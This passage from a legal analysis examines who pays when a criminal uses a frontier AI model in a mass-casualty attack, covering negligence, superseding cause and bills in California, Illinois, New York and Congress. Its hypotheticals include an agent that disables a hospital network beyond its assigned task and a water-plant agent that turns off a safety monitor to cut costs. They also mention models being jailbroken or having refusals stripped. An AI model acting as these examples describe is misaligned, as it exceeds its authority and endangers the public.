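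- the injury was of a kind that the statute was designed to prevent; and
- the victim belonged to the group that the statute was designed to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. New York courts treat the violation of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. Illinois courts treat the violation of a safety statute as rebuttable evidence of negligence.

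Negligence per se settles whether the defendant was careless, but not whether its carelessness caused the harm. Section 669 requires the violation to be a proximate cause of the injury. So families who prove that a developer broke SB 53 must still answer the argument that the man's crime was a superseding cause.

The statute's purpose may help the families do so, as it helped the plaintiff in *Vesely v. Sager* (1971). A driver who had got drunk at a mountain lodge hit Vesely's vehicle. California law made it a crime to serve an obviously drunk customer, but did not expressly let injured people sue. The California Supreme Court allowed Vesely to rely on the violation to show negligence. It also held that the customer's drinking and driving did not automatically relieve the lodge's owner of liability, because they were foreseeable and among the dangers that made serving him careless. The families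 could similarly argue that legislators required developers to manage the risk of weapons attacks because such attacks were a foreseeable danger, so an attack of that kind does not break the chain of causation.

The developer would answer that reporting and publication duties do not set a standard of conduct. A law that requires drivers to stop at a red light defines what a careful driver does, but a law that requires a company to publish a framework does not define how good its safeguards must be. This answer is convincing when the developer's only violation was a missing document or a late report. The families would also have trouble proving causation, since a report due after the attack could not have prevented it. But the delay might matter to victims of a second attack if a timely report would have led other developers to block the same method.

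The developer's answer is weaker if the developer broke a specific promise in its framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. The families would argue that the act turned the promise into a legal duty. The developer would reply that it, rather than the Legislature, chose the safeguard, and may have promised more than reasonable care requires.

Suppose Company A promises that a human will review every flagged conversation within an hour, while Company B promises only "appropriate monitoring". Both take two days to review a flagged conversation. Company A has broken its framework, but Company B may not have. If courts presumed that Company A was negligent, they would penalise it for making the stronger promise and encourage other companies to promise less. A court could avoid this by letting the jury consider the broken promise as evidence, without presuming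 negligence.

False statements raise a different problem of causation. Suppose a developer announces that its model always refuses questions about nerve agents, although its tests show otherwise. A company that runs a chemistry app believes the announcement and does not add its own filter, and an attacker gets dangerous answers through the app. The victims never read the announcement, but they could argue that it contributed to the attack by leading the company to leave out a filter.

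In New York and Illinois, the developer could also argue that using a violation of the act to prove negligence amounts to a private suit to enforce the act. The families would answer that negligence claims existed long before the act and that the savings clause protects them. New York's act says only that it should not be construed to "establish, authorize or create" a private right of action, which fits the families' reading better. A judge might still hesitate to let juries decide violations that legislators left to the attorney general.

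If the attorney general has already won a penalty, a court might prevent the developer from denying the same violation in the families' case. But the developer could still dispute causation, because the state did not have to prove it.

### Risk assessments as evidence of foreseeability

In California, the superseding-cause defence depends on foreseeability, so the risk assessment summaries that large developers publish under SB 53 would give the families evidence before they sued.

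The statutory definition of a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" strengthens that evidence, because a developer that reports a catastrophic risk of biological attacks has in effect described the risk as foreseeable. The developer could reply that assessing a risk does not mean accepting that it exists. If careful tests had found that the model gave little help with biological weapons, the published results would support the defence. A finding that safeguards had reduced a serious risk would be less helpful, because it would show that the developer had foreseen misuse and knew that safety depended on those safeguards.

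Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The families could ask a court to order its disclosure during the lawsuit. SB 53's exemption from California's public records law applies to requests for records held by the state and does not expressly protect the developer's own copies from a court order.

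After an attack, a developer would probably strengthen its framework and would have to publish its reasons for the change. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code generally prevents plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove earlier negligence, but it might not exclude a published statement that the developer had known about the weakness for months.

### The finding on "due care"

The families could also use SB 53's legislative findings to argue that the developer owed a duty to strangers. The Legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Another finding refers to the need for "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". These findings suggest that legislators thought public safety required careful development, and that they expected more care where more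 people could die.

The developer would point out that, as in New York's amended act, no operative section requires due care. On this view, the findings describe what legislators hoped companies would do, not who should pay after an attack. The families could make the modest reply that the word "but" suggests legislators did not think transparency was enough and expected care to come from somewhere else. That could be negligence law, though it could also be the companies' own good practice.

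New York's finding is almost identical but uses "and" instead of "but", so it does not draw the same contrast. The engrossed Illinois text has no findings. The findings in the other two states could influence a judge's view of the developer's duty and of how much care was reasonable, but they do not address superseding causes.

### Sharing responsibility with the attacker

A developer that loses the superseding-cause argument can still blame the attacker for part of the loss. In California, a defendant pays only its own percentage of non-economic damages, such as those for loss of companionship, but any liable defendant may have to pay all of the economic damages, such as those for lost income.

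In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man assaulted outside a bar sued it for poor security. The jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to the attacker, 20 percent to the bar and 5 percent to the victim. The Court of Appeal let the bar use this division to reduce the non-economic damages it owed, even though the attacker had acted intentionally.

Suppose one family has $2 million in economic damages and $10 million in non-economic damages, and the jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to the developer and 80 percent to the man. The developer would pay the full $2 million and 20 percent of the $10 million, a total of $4 million. The man would owe the other $8 million, but he is probably dead or has no money. SB 53 does not change these rules, so a developer could save a lot of money by proving that the man was mostly to blame, even when his crime is not a superseding cause.

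### Laws that address the defence directly

Legislators can change a causation defence expressly. The nearest example is California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of another person or entity.

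The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reported no examples of anyone using the forbidden defence successfully, but described an attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

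The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim of AB 316 but worried that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. They wrote that such evidence might be relevant to causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. Senators clarified the bill in September 2025, and the enacted text expressly allows evidence on all three subjects. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

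In the families' suit, AB 316 would prevent the developer from arguing that the model decided by itself to help the man. The developer could still argue that the man's crime was unforeseeable. The distinction is harder to apply to AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. If a criminal tells an agent to steal from a bank and the agent also disables a hospital's network, the developer cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent chose the hospital by itself. It can still blame the criminal who set the agent to work.

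AB 316 may not apply when the state seeks a penalty, because it covers actions over harm "to the plaintiff". In a penalty case the state is the plaintiff, but other people usually suffered the harm. This makes little difference under SB 53, where the state does not have to prove harm.

The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced AB 316's signing about two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. AB 316 removed one causation defence by name and preserved the others. The same Legislature also wrote a special causal rule into SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which use a "contributing factor" test and then require the company to justify its treatment of the employee with clear and convincing evidence. A court would therefore be unlikely to conclude that these legislators abolished the superseding-cause defence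 without mentioning it.

Other laws help defendants by treating the later actor's conduct as the legal cause of the harm. In 1978, California's Legislature reversed the result in *Vesely* and declared that drinking alcohol, rather than serving it, is the proximate cause of injuries that a drunk person inflicts on others. This protects most bars and party hosts even when the danger was obvious. But a licensed seller can still be liable for serving an obviously drunk minor, and a court can find an adult liable for knowingly giving alcohol at home to someone under 21.

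Congress went further for firearms in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005), which bars many suits against gun makers and sellers over criminal misuse. The law allows some suits over defective designs, but if a deliberate criminal act caused the gun to fire, courts must treat that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the resulting injuries.

| Law | Effect on causation | Who benefits |
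|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California) | Defendants cannot blame an AI system's autonomy, but keep other causation arguments | People suing over harm from AI |
| Alcohol rule (California) | Drinking, not serving, is the proximate cause, with exceptions for minors | Bars and party hosts |
| Firearms immunity act (federal) | A deliberate criminal shooting is the sole proximate cause in a design-defect suit | Gun makers and sellers |
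| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois act | The common-law defence remains | Neither side directly |

The firearms clause can apply even when the shooter did not mean to hurt anyone. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), a 13-year-old boy found his father's pistol, removed the magazine and thought the gun was unloaded. He pulled the trigger and killed his friend. The friend's parents argued that the pistol's design was defective. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled against them because the boy had pulled the trigger deliberately and his conduct was a crime.

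A similar clause for AI would defeat a design-defect claim by the families of the 120 victims, even if the developer knew that a $10,000 filter would have stopped the man. But the same firearms act allows suits against sellers who knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was "a proximate cause" of the harm. If legislators copied that exception too, the families could still sue a developer that had knowingly broken a safety law, and the man's crime would not automatically defeat their claim.

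## Which bills would shield developers or hold them strictly liable?

The enacted frontier safety laws leave victims free to sue for negligence, but an Illinois bill would block most of those suits after the deadliest attacks. A New York bill would make developers pay for some injuries even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. California considered a bill that gave a defence to developers with a private safety certificate, but enacted it without that defence. Congress could also override state law entirely.

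### The Illinois shield for critical harms

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from liability for very large disasters, including those in which a criminal used a model. It defines "critical harm" much as New York's RAISE Act did in June 2025. It keeps the phrase "caused or materially enabled", the two kinds of harm (weapons attacks and largely autonomous crimes) and the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but it has no rule on intervening human actors.

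Illinois would protect developers with the same definition that New York used to impose duties on them. To win a negligence case, victims must prove factual cause. If they do so by showing that the model's help made the attack possible, they have more or less conceded that the model materially enabled it, which brings the case within the Illinois shield.

A developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To keep the protection, it would also have to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, including testing, risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and monitoring after release, and the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them.

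The shield requires the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. Suppose a company promises to monitor conversations for weapons questions, then switches off the monitoring a week after release to save money. It could still claim the shield unless that decision was reckless.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by letting a US federal agency study and evaluate its models. It could also qualify by complying with another state's substantially similar framework, so a company that followed California's SB 53 might gain protection from lawsuits even though SB 53 itself offers none. A developer could skip the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated.

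### How the shield would end a negligence suit

Suppose an engineer emails her manager to recommend a $10,000 filter for questions about biological weapons. The manager forgets to read the email, and the company releases the model without the filter. The man in the opening hypothetical gets the help he needs and kills 120 people.

In an ordinary negligence case, the families could argue that a reasonable company would have read the email and that the filter would have stopped him. The superseding-cause defence would probably fail.

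Under SB 3444, the court would never reach that defence. It would ask whether the developer had been reckless and whether it had published and followed its protocol. Forgetting to read an email is careless but usually not reckless, so the claim would usually fail if the developer had met the protocol requirements. Unlike the firearms immunity act's rule on design-defect suits, the shield does not depend on causation, so it would defeat a negligence claim even if the families could prove that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths.

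The families would have a good case if the manager had instead read the email, understood that the model could guide an amateur through making a weapon, and released the model anyway to beat a competitor, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk.

Even then, the developer might have another argument, because the definition of critical harm covers harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", but the exception applies only if the developer recklessly "caused" the harm. The developer could revive the superseding-cause argument by saying that it recklessly enabled the deaths but that the man caused them. This would probably fail for the usual reason, that the crime was foreseeable, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by using the same phrase in both places.

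Because of the casualty threshold, a careless developer could owe less after a deadlier attack. Suppose a developer would owe $5 million for each death its carelessness allowed. If an attack killed 90 people and seriously injured nobody else, the developer would owe $450 million. If it killed 120, the shield would apply and a merely careless developer would owe nothing.

The shield would probably not stop the state from seeking a penalty under SB 315, because those penalties are for a developer's own violations. It also would not necessarily protect a developer from a lawsuit in another state over an attack there.

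### Who supported the shield and who opposed it

OpenAI publicly supported SB 3444 in April 2026. A Wired report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) described this as an apparent change of strategy, since OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could make AI companies liable. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for the bill. She argued that a patchwork of state rules could create friction without meaningfully improving safety, and that state laws can work if they help bring about a consistent federal system (PPC Land, 2026). A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

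Niedermeyer's argument supports common rules on testing and disclosure better than it supports immunity, because states could require the same documents from every developer and still let victims sue. A stronger argument for a shield is that a single catastrophe could bankrupt almost any developer, and a company facing this risk may withhold useful models. But this risk would also justify a cap on damages or compulsory insurance, and either could leave the families some compensation.

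Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the company's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." "All" was an exaggeration, because the bill did not protect reckless developers or cover smaller harms.

Anthropic instead backed SB 3261. Munis says the bill would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would create a system for reporting incidents. It would also make developers liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, bodily injury or death, including through self-harm. That liability seems meant to protect children who use chatbots, not victims of a weapons attack.

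Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are unusual standards for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, since the law typically holds them responsible whatever their state of mind. She also thought it would be very hard to prove that a company had intentionally caused harm involving AI. Her first point assumes that developing a frontier model legally counts as a highly dangerous activity, which courts have not established. Even if it doesn't, SB 3444 would be more lenient to developers than ordinary negligence law, which applies to far less dangerous businesses.

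Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI project, said 90 percent of the Illinois residents his group polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question he described did not include SB 3444's conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of opposition to the bill itself.

PPC Land reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief from liability. The Senate extended the bill's deadline several times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee when the last deadline expired on 22 May, according to Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). That was still the last recorded action in mid-June.

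OpenAI has since put more emphasis on binding rules. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the state laws OpenAI had supported. He also endorsed four California bills, admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and wrote that the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

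Lehane did not mention SB 3444 or say whether victims should be able to sue, so his statement did not clearly withdraw OpenAI's support for a shield. The change was also only partial, because a spokesperson had already told Politico in April that OpenAI wanted state laws with penalties similar to those in California and New York. A company can support penalties for breaking rules and also support immunity from private suits without contradicting itself.

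### New York's strict-liability bill

Assemblymember Alex Bores took the opposite approach in a bill he introduced on 9 June 2025, the date of the final print of his RAISE Act. The bill, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power, and excludes defamation claims.

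Victims would have to prove that the model's conduct was the factual and proximate cause of their injuries, and that the same conduct by an adult human of sound mind would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Suppose a city uses an AI agent to run its water-treatment plant. The agent turns off a safety monitor to reduce costs, and 30 residents fall ill. A human operator who did this would be negligent. If neither the city nor the firm that adapted the model for it could have anticipated the agent's decision, the developer would have to pay, no matter how thoroughly it had tested the model.

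The developer would have a defence if the agent had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. For example, a careful operator might have made the same decision after a false sensor reading. A second defence covers a "capabilities failure", in which the model does not perform as well as the user expected. The developer would not be liable if the agent missed a rare contaminant that a careful engineer would also have missed.

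The bill does not make clear who bears the burden of proof on the model's conduct. The residents must show that the conduct would have been negligent for a human, but the first defence requires the developer to show that the conduct met the human standard of care. If the evidence were evenly balanced, a court would have to decide which rule took priority.

For torts that require a mental state, such as fraud, the model would be presumed to have had the mental state that a person acting the same way would have had. The developer could rebut this presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that software has no mental states.

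### Why intended misuse falls outside it

The man who kills 120 people is a user, and the relevant conduct is the model's help with his weapon. A human scientist who knowingly gave him the same help would be committing a crime, so the families might meet the test that compares the model's conduct with a human's. But their strict-liability claim would fail because the man asked for the help and intended to get it.

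The exclusion would apply even if he had jailbroken the model or stolen its weights, because he would still be a user who intended the conduct. It would also apply if another company had deliberately removed the model's refusals so that the model would help people make weapons. The families could still sue for negligence, because the bill does not replace existing claims.

The exclusion is harder to apply when a model goes beyond its user's plan. Suppose a man asks how to poison one colleague, and the model suggests, unprompted, a method that would kill everyone in the building. He uses it, and 120 people die. The families would argue that he neither intended nor anticipated the suggestion when he asked. The developer would reply that he intended the help once he chose to use it. The families seem to have the better reading, because the bill's test concerns the model's conduct, not the harm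 the user later caused. They would still have to prove proximate cause, and the developer's best argument against it would be that he chose to follow the suggestion.

The words "could have been reasonably anticipated" might also make it easier for the developer of a notoriously unsafe model to escape strict liability than for the developer of a model with a good reputation. If a model is known for exceeding its instructions, its developer could argue that any user should have expected it to do so. In a negligence case, however, that developer's carelessness would be easier to prove.

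BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) records the bill's referral to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology in January 2026 and no further action by February. If the Legislature does not pass it by the end of the two-year session in December, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### The arguments about strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has helped legislators in New York and Rhode Island write bills that would increase developers' liability. In February 2025 he supported Rhode Island's House Bill 5224. *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (Weil, 2025) starts from the principle that victims should have a remedy when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable. His other main argument, which he made to Politico, is that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks.

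Negligence law also gives developers an incentive to take precautions, but only those a court would expect. Suppose a new training method costs $5 million and would reduce expected harm by $8 million. If no other company has tried it, a jury is unlikely to call a developer careless for not using it, so negligence law gives the developer little reason to spend the money. Under strict liability, the developer would save $3 million on average by adopting the method. This argument for strict liability is strong in the case of frontier AI because the developer usually knows much more than a court about which precautions might work.

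Weil's principle concerns what an AI system does, so it fits a bill that excludes intended misuse. The incentive argument could support a broader bill, since the New York bill would add no new pressure on the developer when a user intends to kill. Legislators could extend strict liability to misuse, but the developer would then pay for a stranger's deliberate crime even after taking every precaution anyone could have suggested.

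One objection is that strict liability may make developers too cautious. As discussed earlier, Ramakrishnan worried that their models would refuse ordinary medical questions. Developers also receive only part of the benefit of their models. Suppose a model is worth $900 million to hospitals, earns its developer $100 million and causes $150 million of harm. Society gains $750 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $50 million and might withdraw the model. It could instead charge hospitals more, since they pay far less than the model is worth to them. The developer of a free open-weight model cannot do that, so the objection is stronger for open models.

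Another objection is that a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer with $5 billion may treat a $50 billion disaster much like a $5 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. This limits deterrence under negligence law too, but it matters especially for strict liability, because many people support strict liability as a way to make companies account for the full cost of their activities.

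Compulsory insurance would help with this problem. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Politico that it would be a decent step and would encourage insurers to work out how large the risks are. PPC Land compares AI with nuclear power, for which the federal Price-Anderson Act led to industry-funded insurance pools that paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Weil doubted that legislators could simply copy this system. Scientists know reasonably well how to prevent nuclear accidents, so regulators can require the right precautions, but there is no consensus on how to prevent AI accidents. He argued that if the government covered the largest AI losses without strong safety rules, it would be giving up on reducing those risks.

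Two other Illinois bills would rely on product liability law. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supported H.B. 5044, which would treat chatbots as products and allow strict liability for the harm they cause. This would remove the argument that a chatbot's answers are speech rather than a product. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), or SB 3590, would allow claims against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. Someone who deploys a system could also be liable as a developer if they intentionally misused it contrary to the express warranty and the misuse proximately caused the harm. That could help victims when the deployer is a company with money, but not when the deployer is a person who is dead or bankrupt and cannot pay damages.

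### How California's certification defence disappeared

An early version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have given developers a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage if their model was certified when someone was injured. The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct. California's attorney general would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. These bodies would have checked whether developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices.

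This protection was broader than the Illinois shield. It had no casualty threshold, so it would have applied to a single injury, and its exception did not mention recklessness. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. But the families of the 120 victims would still have lost their case, because only the model's status when the victims were injured mattered.

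Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* defended the idea as a way to prevent harm rather than rely on lawsuits afterwards. It argued that certification would reward companies for acting early and make their legal position more predictable. Certification also has an advantage over SB 3444, because an outside expert would examine the developer's precautions before the developer received any protection.

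The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the bill, argued that immunity discourages careful planning and forces injured people to absorb losses for which they are not responsible. It also questioned the independence of the certifiers, which would have audited their own ties to the industry. The attorney general could have rejected a certifier's plan but not modified it. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which often disagree about liability, both opposed the bill.

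A later 2025 version replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care, which plaintiffs could rebut with evidence to the contrary (Plural Policy, 2025). The families could have used the engineer's unread email as that evidence. Since plaintiffs normally have to prove carelessness anyway, the presumption would have helped developers much less than the original defence.

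The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 kept no immunity or presumption from earlier versions. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which a developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" when someone sues over harm from AI. The developer can present the audit to the jury, and the plaintiff can argue that it missed something obvious. The act also does not make anyone liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards.

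The act now provides for "independent verification organizations" with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. Audits are voluntary, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements and criteria. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments on 24 August 2026 that removed a proposed state AI safety commission and confirmed that audits were not mandatory. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said in a California State Senate statement that the law takes effect on 1 January.

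### What Congress could change

On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to limit state regulation of AI in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework's recommendations do not change the law. According to PPC Land, the framework argues that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development crosses state lines and affects national security. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) adds that the framework cautions against vague standards and open-ended liability.

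The effect on misuse cases would depend on how Congress wrote these ideas into law. A ban on state regulation of AI development would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because all three require developers to write frameworks and report incidents. It would not necessarily stop the families from suing for negligence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law displaced common-law claims about a medical device because those claims counted as state requirements. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), however, it allowed a suit over a boat motor even though a different federal law displaced state safety regulations. If Congress wanted to end or preserve these suits, it would need to say so clearly.

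Congress could instead forbid states to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. This might have less effect than it seems, because California's attorney general would argue that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own promises, not for the man's attack, and the families would argue that compensation is not a penalty. Punitive damages would be harder to defend, since their purpose is to punish, although the families could say that the damages punish the developer's own recklessness. A broader ban on all state-law liability for a third party's misuse would end the families' negligence claim.

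Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. It would not help the developer in the hypothetical, because the man was not providing a professional service. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim against AI developers. The families might be able to sue under it, but they would probably still have to prove that the missing filter made the model defective and caused the deaths.

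Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft generally followed the White House's priorities but differed notably on developers' liability, according to Alston & Bird (2026). A 2025 attempt to limit state AI laws through the annual defence bill failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). When Illinois enacted SB 315, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still described federal legislation as unlikely in the near term. In September, Lehane reported that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and urged lawmakers to act before adjourning.

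The Illinois shield in SB 3444 would also stop applying if the federal government created overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Developers would then face ordinary negligence claims again unless Congress provided its own immunity.

### The 120 deaths under each rule

Suppose the developer carelessly forgot the $10,000 filter, which would have stopped the man. If each family has the same losses as in the earlier example and the developer again bears 20 percent of the fault, it would owe $4 million per family under California's rules, or $480 million in total. The man would owe the other $960 million, which he cannot pay. The table uses the same division of fault throughout for easier comparison, although Illinois and New York have their own rules.

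| Rule | Who pays if the developer was careless but not reckless | What the families must prove against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Developer owes $480 million; the man owes the rest | Duty, carelessness, and factual and proximate cause |
| SB 3444, with the required documents published and followed | Only the man | That the developer caused the deaths intentionally or recklessly |
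| SB 813 as proposed in March 2025, with a certified model | Only the man | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 as signed | Same as ordinary negligence | Same as ordinary negligence; an audit is evidence but does not decide the case |
| New York's strict-liability bill | Same as ordinary negligence, because the strict-liability claim fails | For strict liability, that neither the user nor a modifier intended or could have anticipated the model's conduct; otherwise negligence |
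| Strict liability extended to intended misuse (hypothetical) | Developer and the man | That the model factually and proximately caused the deaths |
| Federal bar on state penalties for a third party's crime | Probably the same as ordinary negligence | Same as ordinary negligence |
| Federal bar on all state liability for a third party's crime | Only the man | A federal claim, if Congress provides one |

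If the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, the families would lose under ordinary negligence as well. Only the hypothetical strict-liability rule would make the developer pay, and even then the developer could argue that the man's crime was the sole proximate cause, unless the legislature ruled that argument out.

If the manager had read the email and deliberately ignored it, SB 3444 would probably not protect the company, and the families could recover the same $480 million and perhaps punitive damages. The original SB 813 certificate might still have defeated their claim, because knowingly taking a risk differs from intending the harm.
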